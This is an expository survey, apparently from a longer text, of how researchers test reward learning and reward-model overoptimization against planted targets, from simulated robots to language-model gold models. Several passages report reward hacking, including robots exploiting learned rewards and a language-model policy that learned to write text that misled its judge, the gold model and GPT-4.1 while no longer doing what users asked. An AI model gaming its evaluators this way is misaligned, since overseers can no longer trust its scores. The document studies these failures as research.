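Unlike the Stochastic teacher, the Mistake teacher gets easy questions wrong as often as close ones. The Myopic teacher imitates a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight and the first ten about 1%.

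The Skip and Equal teachers use a threshold of a tenth of the agent's current average reward per clip, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. If the average is 25, the Equal teacher calls a tie whenever the rewards for two clips are within 2.5 of each other.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. One was an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. The other, PEBBLE, lets the agent explore before the first question and rescores its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Neither algorithm had information about its teacher's flaw. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with the Stochastic and Mistake teachers, which give wrong answers. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the Myopic teacher.

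On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. This may be because the Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the learner gives that answer as much weight as any other.

A standard remedy for wrong labels is to train the reward model as if each label had only a 95% chance of being correct. This barely helped with the Mistake teacher. Choosing better pairs for the teacher to compare helped more. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE learned most when the teacher compared the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicted with the least confidence, even though the Equal teacher labeled more of those pairs as ties. But Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar selection method made results worse on some of their tasks.

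Because each teacher has a single flaw, researchers can trace a failure to its cause. Real people probably have several flaws at once, and Lee and colleagues note that their program can combine them. Other researchers have reused the teachers, for example in *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning from noisy preferences.

### One fault at a time

A low score on a walking robot doesn't show which part of a method failed, so Freire and colleagues designed the DERAIL tasks to help locate the fault. The tasks follow three rules. *Isolation* means each task tests one ability or one known fault, so a failure points to its cause. *Parsimony* means each task is as simple as possible, so it runs quickly and works with many algorithms. *Coverage* means the tasks together test a broad range of abilities. The researchers ran each algorithm 15 times per task and scored it on a scale where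 random behaviour is 0 and the expert's behaviour is 1.

**RiskyPath** tests whether an algorithm handles chance correctly. The agent can take a safe route that reaches the goal in two moves, or a one-move shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or a trap. The goal gives a reward of 1 per step and the trap gives −100, and the agent can't leave either. If the agent makes five moves and collects its reward after each, the safe route earns 4, while the shortcut earns 5 if it reaches the goal and −500 if it reaches the trap. The shortcut averages −247.5, so the expert takes the safe route.

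Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known 2008 method, assumes that the probability of an expert following a path grows exponentially with the path's total reward. This treats the lucky shortcut as a path the expert could choose. The method may therefore infer a reward that favours the shortcut, since 5 is more than 4. It scored badly on RiskyPath, as Freire and colleagues expected. A later version, which separates the expert's choices from chance, did well.

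**EarlyTerm** is a pair of tasks, one in which every step earns +1 and one in which every step earns −1. Each has three states. From the first, the agent can only move to the second. From the second, it can go back to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. The expert moves between the first two states in the +1 task and ends the episode as soon as it can in the −1 task.

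The imitation algorithm that had trouble here is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that looks like the expert's. Many imitation learning programs wrongly give the end of an episode a value of 0. If the classifier's reward is always positive, say 0.5 per step, ten steps earn 5 and leaving after two earns 1, so the agent stays, whatever the expert did. If the programmer instead makes the reward always negative, say −0.5 per step, ten steps total −5 and leaving after two totals −1, so the agent leaves.

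Freire and colleagues found that the two implementations that failed the −1 task were biased towards staying. A third was biased towards leaving, so it matched the expert in the −1 task but did worse than random in the +1 task.

Learning from comparisons failed on the twins for a different reason. The implementation compared only clips of equal length, which always earn the same reward in these tasks, so the agent kept the random reward model it had started with. Some runs matched the expert by luck, and others did no better than random.

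**Branching** tests exploration. The agent makes ten choices in a row, each between two options, and reaches the rewarded goal only if all ten are correct. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. An algorithm that imitates an expert can copy the correct sequence, but a preference learner has to reach the goal by chance before a teacher can prefer a clip that shows it, and has to do so several times before the reward model changes much.

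Freire and colleagues think preference learning can get stuck in this way on other tasks too. When the agent first reaches a good new state, the reward model has no data about it and gives it an arbitrary score, probably lower than the score of a fairly good state already in its data. Training then steers the agent away from the new state, so the teacher never sees enough clips of it to correct the score.

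They tried several ways of keeping the agent's behaviour varied:

- Training the policy more slowly helped a little on Branching.
- Having the agent act at random 10% of the time while it collected clips gave the most stable results, with scores similar to or higher than the original's on every task.
- Paying a bonus for behaviour that had rarely appeared in the comparisons also helped on Branching. But it did badly on two tasks with very many possible states, probably because the agent explored too much.

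Preference learning does better in another task, **InitShift**, where the learner starts in a different place from the expert. The expert always goes right, to a prize worth 2. The learner starts on the left branch, where going left earns 1 and going right loses 1. No demonstration covers this branch. Algorithms that had learned to value the expert's actions went right and did worse than random, while the preference learner compared the two outcomes directly and succeeded. A benchmark with only one of these two tasks would have been misleading about whether demonstrations or comparisons are better.

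### Training a second policy

Most experiments of this kind score the policy that trained alongside the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues argue that this can hide a bad reward model. They froze the learned reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and scored that policy under the planted reward.

McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose planted reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large joint movements. A Bradley–Terry teacher made 2,000 comparisons in every run, while the original policy's training varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each model, for a total of 50 retraining runs.

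More training made the original policies better but the new policies worse. The reward models from the 8-million-step runs would have looked best under the usual evaluation.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause is which clips the teacher saw. A policy that practises more between rounds of questions soon gets good at running, so most clips in an 8-million-step run showed good running, while those in a 1-million-step run covered the whole range from bad to good. A new policy starts out flailing, and a reward model trained mostly on good running gives it little information about how to get from flailing to running.

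This may not matter to someone who only wants the original policy, since they can discard the reward model. But McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method hasn't really learned a reward function. It also wouldn't work for anyone who later wanted to train a more capable agent on the same reward.

They found a second cause in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward by staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely goes outside, so the comparisons contain little about the outer room, and the reward model mistakenly gives some squares there very high scores. A new policy may head for those squares. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The five models tend to make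 different errors outside the data, so averaging reduces the mistaken high scores.

The original policies scored about the same with one reward model or five, so a researcher who hadn't retrained would have seen no reason to use five.

McKinney and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. Their target rewards are simple. In a smaller grid world, extra practice didn't make the new policies worse, even though the learned reward moved further from the target, as measured by EPIC distance. Other researchers have seen retraining fail in more complex tasks, but possibly for different reasons, and the remedies that worked here may not work at a larger scale.

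### Accurate reward models, bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, which put its spoon behind the patient's head, also trained on a frozen reward. A simpler robot in the same study, Reacher, only had to move the tip of its arm to a target. Its reward model got 96.6% of unseen comparisons right. The robot trained on that reward folded its arm and spun. It succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the planted reward.

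In the training data, joint speed was slightly correlated with the reward the robot earned, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This had little effect on the scores of the training clips. But a robot trained to maximize the learned reward can spin its joints much faster than the robots in those clips, and at high enough speeds the speed term outweighs everything else in the learned reward.

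In a simulation, Tien and colleagues could change one possible cause at a time. Removing inputs unrelated to the target, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on Reacher, and removing more of them improved it further. This didn't help the feeding robot, because the target did depend on the input that misled its reward model, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

Four simple remedies failed on the itch-scratching robot task: more comparisons, a larger reward model, error-free answers and the removal of irrelevant inputs. The target reward is for a scratching motion, which depends on where the arm touches, how hard it presses and how far it has moved since the last contact. The reward model had all of this information but failed to combine it. When Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched, performance rose sharply.

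In a separate feeding experiment, they tested the effect of withholding important information by hiding the food from the reward model. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time. When the food was visible to the reward model, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A robot trained directly on the planted reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed this information.

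Tien and colleagues gave teachers several of the flaws from B-Pref and found that the robots' behaviour got much worse even though test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

As a remedy, Tien and colleagues tried one version of a penalty for straying from the situations in the training data. Performance got even worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty too.

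### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In the examples so far, the learner has had to work out the reward from feedback. Experiments in the video game CoinRun show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when it trains on the correct reward.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents often missed the coin and kept going to the end of the level.

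The reward was correct, but in every training level, an agent that ran to the right-hand end earned exactly as much as one that looked for the coin, so training did not favor either goal. The same thing happened in the worked example, where length always matched accuracy.

The share of coins collected can be a misleading score. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent ran past coins it could have collected, and picked up the others because they happened to be in its way.

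*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough to fix the problem, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

Bad behaviour alone doesn't prove that a learned reward is wrong. Tien and colleagues could blame their learned rewards because those rewards scored the failing robots above the successful ones. In CoinRun, an agent gets more reward for collecting the coin than for running past it, so the fault lies in the training.

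### Scoring a reward by its rankings

Training a new policy for every learned reward can take too long. A cheaper approach is to check how the reward ranks behaviour that researchers have already recorded. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC). A trajectory is a record of what an agent did from start to finish. The score takes pairs of trajectories and compares the learned reward's choice in each pair with the teacher's:

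TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the learned reward and the teacher agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and Y is the number tied only under the teacher. The TAC runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If the two agree on eight pairs out of ten and disagree on the other two, the TAC is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Without ties, the TAC equals twice the ranking accuracy minus 1.

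Unlike EPIC, TAC doesn't need a known reward, because a person's choices are enough. In a planted-target test, the target makes the choices.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* used TAC in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two planted rewards for each. The researchers asked a language model to write a reward function from a very detailed description of the target. The result scored 1.00 for a traffic reward equal to the average speed of all vehicles, but 0.21 for an insulin reward that put the patient's health first. Their own method has the language model compare imagined outcomes and learns a reward from its answers. Using the same descriptions, it scored 0.97 and 0.84 on these two rewards. Both methods did badly on the other traffic reward, which trades speed against safe distances. Direct writing scored 0.17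 and the new method scored 0.20.

The researchers chose TAC over training policies because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation, with up to 5,760 steps in an episode. They also argue that TAC checks how a reward ranks all the trajectories, while a policy's performance depends only on the ones the reward ranks highest.

An agent seeks out whatever the reward ranks highest, so errors in its top rankings matter most. Reacher's reward model got 96.6% of comparisons right (a TAC of about 0.93 if there were no ties), yet the robot still spun in place. The 500 trajectories in the lockdown, insulin and traffic tests came from policies in training on the planted reward, so they may contain few examples of the strange behaviour that a wrong reward would encourage.

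Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, also trained policies. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander so that the reward matched an expert's choices between video clips. Six of them saw the TAC after every change. Landers trained on these six practitioners' final rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see the TAC. The groups were very small, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

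Muslimani and colleagues then turned TAC into a training objective, Soft-TAC. The usual objective, cross-entropy, corrects the reward model most strongly on the answers it gets most wrong. If the model scores the rejected clip 3 points above the preferred one, cross-entropy applies about 95% of its maximum correction. Soft-TAC at its basic setting applies about 1% of its maximum, so that answer has almost no effect on training. This helps if the answer was a mistake or the model cannot fit it.

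One experiment used a programmed target in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The teacher preferred the faster lap in each of 1,429 comparisons, and the learner could adjust only the weight on progress along the track. Training with cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5, because the answers that the model couldn't fit cancelled out the rest. Training with Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0. Averaged over 552 cars, the best laps took 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with cross-entropy.

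The advantage was smaller with human labels. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, Muslimani and colleagues used human ratings collected for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), a study of learning from labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Policies trained with Soft-TAC earned 1,011 under the built-in reward and those trained with cross-entropy earned 991, not a significant difference. Policies trained on the built-in reward itself earned 2,540.

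### What the simulations leave out

The targets in these worlds are usually made from quantities that the learner can already measure. HalfCheetah's reward combines its speed and its joint movements, and the learner receives both as numbers. The lander study assumed that its eight features were enough to express what the expert wanted. Nobody can give a learner a complete list of the features that people care about, and a missing feature can make a reward model fail, as the itch-scratching robot's did until someone supplied the right one.

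The tasks also avoid some common difficulties. Lee and colleagues gave their robots exact joint readings instead of camera images, and used target rewards that arrive steadily during the task instead of only at the end. They didn't test whether a learned reward still works in a world with different physics.

Researchers sometimes adjust the target to suit the teacher. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize large forces in the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see those forces. This made the comparison between human and programmed teachers fairer, but it also removed a problem that real overseers face, since they may not be able to see everything that matters.

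"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports training Hopper, a simulated robot, to do backflips using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers had no formula for a good backflip to check this against, so they used a video as evidence that it had learned the right behavior.

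## A reward model in place of human judges

A few lines of code can score how well a robot runs, but not how good an essay is. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled the comparisons that the learner trained on and scored the finished policy. Most later tests of this kind on language models copy their design.

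Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters. A language model generated pairs of replies to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model picked the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

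They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n replies to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores train the policy.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which reply a small proxy picked as the number of replies grew.

| Number of replies | Reply with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
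|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the right answer highest among ten replies, but among 100 it scored a tornado highest. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, while averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which makes the pothole the better answer in these experiments because the gold score is the target by definition.

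### How far the policy has moved

Optimizing harder moves a policy further from where it started. Researchers usually measure this distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Each reply from the optimized policy has one probability under that policy and another under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and it is 0 if the policy has not changed.

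Suppose a policy gives each of two replies half the time, and optimization raises one of them to 90%. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of its square root, d = √KL, which is about 0.61 here.

Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.91 nats. For n = 60,000, it is 11.00 − 1.00, or 10.00 nats. Choosing from sixty times as many replies adds only about four nats.

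### The two laws

As d grows, the proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gain in gold score, R, over the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β sets how fast the losses build up. Their values depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

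The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The table works through one case of each, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
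| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20.1 nats |
| Gold gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL where the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at about 1,400 replies per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, so a developer using best-of-n would probably never see that. A long reinforcement learning run can go much further past its peak.

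Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, since almost any hump-shaped formula with two adjustable numbers can fit a hump. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of each curve and checking it on the rest. That formula can't be right near the start of the curve, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

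### What changes the curve

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given proxy size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy, and only β shrank as the proxies got larger.

Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons didn't change it.

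Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one didn't exploit the proxy any sooner.

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization with a *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward as the policy moves further from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy didn't move as far, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

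They also warn against comparing methods by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may be far past the peak for another.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy can move up to K nats, the largest possible gain in gold score grows roughly as

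√min(log M, K)

The K comes from a proof that a policy which moves K nats can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations of gold reward. This limit is linear in d, like the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

The log M comes from the number of different replies compared, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, a comparison gives no information about any other reply, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with N.

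If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 360,000 comparisons would support only 1.41 times as much gain as 600, because log 360,000 is twice log 600. The rule also suggests that K should increase by the same amount as log M, so ten times as much data justifies moving the policy about 2.3 nats further.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on different amounts of this data and recorded each proxy's peak gold score in best-of-n sampling. With error-free labels, a curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only 57% for the smallest proxy.

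A curve based on log M, without the square root, did almost as well. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% with the square root, and it fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root had a small but statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies. The experiment is strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns and weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies and only selected or reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written.

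### Four Goodhart effects

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using four versions of the law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

The **regressional** effect occurs when the proxy score is the gold score plus random error. Picking the reply with the highest proxy score then partly selects for errors that raise the score. If the gold score and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a reply 2 points above average on the proxy score will, on average, be only 1 point above average on the gold score. This effect makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall, so it can't by itself explain overoptimization.

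**Extremal.** Optimization can produce replies unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. Tien and colleagues' robot that spun its joints failed in the same way. Gao and colleagues think this effect is the main cause of the fall in the gold score, and therefore of β.

The **causal** effect arises when the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In this experiment, the causal effect would look much like the regressional one, so the curves can't be used to tell them apart.

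In the **adversarial** case, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their experiment because they thought their models were too weak. They warned that their laws might break down with more capable models.

The design also can't show any gap between the labels and what people really want, because the gold model's labels are the target.

### Testing remedies

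A gold model lets researchers check whether a remedy raises the target score or only the proxy score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the use of several proxies at once. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the data, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained five proxies on the same data, each with different random starting values and a different data order.

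They combined the five scores in three ways. Suppose four proxies give reply A 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7, while all five give reply B 2.5 points.

| Combined score | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lowest of the five | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 |

The average favours reply A because of one proxy's mistake. The other two rules favour reply B.

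In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with either of the two cautious rules, even with flipped labels, but they did see it with the average when labels were flipped. Compared with a single proxy, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single proxy, preventing it required a penalty 20 times larger, which greatly reduced performance. The KL penalty was therefore useful here alongside an ensemble, although it had been no better than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

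An ensemble doesn't help if all its members make the same mistake (Eisenstein et al., 2023). In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that policies still overoptimized against ensembles of four proxies, which they attribute to such shared mistakes.

To find where the proxy goes wrong, Dai and colleagues divided the policy's replies by whether every token (a word or part of a word) could plausibly come next in the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the replies met this condition and 58.1% when they didn't. A growing share of replies failed the condition as training went on, so the policy was moving toward replies that the proxy scored less reliably.

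Their remedy is to train the reward model both to score replies and to predict the next token in its own training data. During reinforcement learning, a token that this data doesn't support gets the lowest possible value, while supported tokens keep their values. A KL penalty discourages every change from the starting policy, including changes that the proxy can score accurately. With three sizes of proxy, the new method kept the gold score rising and beat all five alternatives they tried.

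In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) redesigned the reward model. Their version compresses each reply into an internal summary, and training penalizes information in the summary that doesn't help predict which reply is preferred, in order to remove irrelevant features such as length. In reinforcement learning against a standard proxy, the gold score eventually fell, but with InfoRM it kept rising, with or without flipped labels. They also noticed that overoptimized replies have unusual summaries. Developers can check for these without a gold model, which they don't have in practice.

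Each of these remedies did well in its inventors' tests, but ensembles did much worse in Dai and colleagues' tests than in Coste and colleagues'. A good result with one gold model and one set of proxies may not carry over to others. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the policy to responses familiar to the reward model doesn't help if the reward model has learned the wrong preferences about those responses.

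### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and let the models move different distances from the starting policy. They used GPT-4 to judge the summaries because they had no gold model, so this was not strictly a planted-target test.

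The share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference rose and then fell as the models moved further. Models with the most freedom to move did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which formula is right.

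The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and the largest was much less prone to it. In DPO the policy also defines the implicit reward, so a small policy means a small proxy. This result therefore need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length, since DPO tends to produce longer and longer replies. The correction changed the curve but didn't remove the fall, so the models must have been exploiting something besides length.

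### Repeated rounds

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest replies, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict that covering a distance d in k equal rounds, instead of one, would raise the gold score by an extra β × d × log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a policy that moves a distance of 10 would gain 0.79 in one round and 6.33 in four. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

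In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth, and the gains levelled off after about three. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from its original version each round.

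Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that starts each round where the last one stopped. When Wolf and colleagues trained a policy this way, it never recovered from overoptimizing in the early rounds, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. So repeated rounds do help, but apparently because the reward model improves, not because several short steps are safer than one long one.

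### Does accuracy predict the gold score?

Without a gold model, a developer can't see where the peak is. Developers usually rely instead on the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which Shang and colleagues found to be a poor guide.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) got a more favourable result. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another directly against the gold model, then measured the first policy's gain as a share of the second's. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Their reward models differed mainly in label noise, which may have made accuracy look more useful than it is when models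 differ in other ways.

Even in Wen and colleagues' experiment, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test set compared middling replies with poor ones, but for reinforcement learning, comparing very good replies with middling ones worked better. The researchers suggest that this is because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards higher-scoring replies, so mistakes about those replies matter more.

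*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, shows a similar limit without a gold model. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results in reinforcement learning, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest scorers didn't help at all when they were built from a different base model than the policy.

A more accurate reward model can even produce a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that give their verdicts in words. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes on short stories. They trained some smaller judges to give only a verdict and others to reason first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold score in seven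 of eight settings. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

The gold model in this study also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared some preferences with the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42 of them, which is close to even. In one setting, the policy trained by a verdict-only judge had a high gold score even though 94% of its stories opened with the same line.

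Raychev and colleagues confirmed that larger judges generally lead to higher gold scores, even when the judge is larger than the policy. Their results on policy size were less similar to those of Gao and colleagues. With reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4-billion-parameter one after about 320. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Gao and colleagues measured the peak by KL divergence rather than training steps.

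### When the policy fools the gold model

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the adversarial effect that Gao and colleagues had expected from stronger models. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold model and trained smaller judges on its scores.

With judges that didn't reason, the policies' proxy scores again approached the maximum while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

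With judges that had learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning, the gold score rose instead of falling, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read the replies, they found that one of the best-scoring policies had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned to write text that misled both the judge and the gold model into giving high scores. They rewrote the gold model's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but the trick still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular public benchmark, where this 8-billion-parameter policy outranked several much stronger models at creative writing.

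The judges' accuracy did not predict these results. A small judge that had imitated the gold model's reasoning scored 85.9 on a 100-point scale of agreement with it, and one that had learned to reason without imitation scored 85.1. Policies trained with the imitating judge fooled the gold model, while those trained with the other judge overoptimized in the usual way. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges had also learned without imitation, which may be why the policies trained with them didn't show the same late rise.

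Liu and colleagues' policy succeeded by the standard of a gold-model test, because its score under the planted target went up. Overoptimization would have seemed fixed to anyone who saw only the gold scores.

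## Rules and checkable answers as targets for preference training

Liu and colleagues' policy raised its gold score by writing text that exploited the gold model's errors. A program that checks whether a sum comes to 24 is much harder to exploit. Some researchers therefore test preference training on targets that a rule, a small classifier or an exact check can score. Such scoring takes little compute, and its results are hard to dispute. But a program can check very little of what people want from a chatbot, and the model may already have seen such simple tasks in its training data.

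### Positive film reviews

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they tested it on film reviews. A language model received the first few words of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The true reward came from a sentiment classifier, a model that estimates whether a text is positive or negative. The language model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier picked the more positive one in every pair, for a total of 150,000 comparisons.

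The experiment compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some PPO runs used a reward model trained on the preference comparisons, and others used the classifier's scores directly.

A policy can often gain reward by moving further from its starting point, so the fair comparison is how much reward each method gains for a given KL divergence. Both methods try to maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence, and the best possible policy has an exact formula:

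π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

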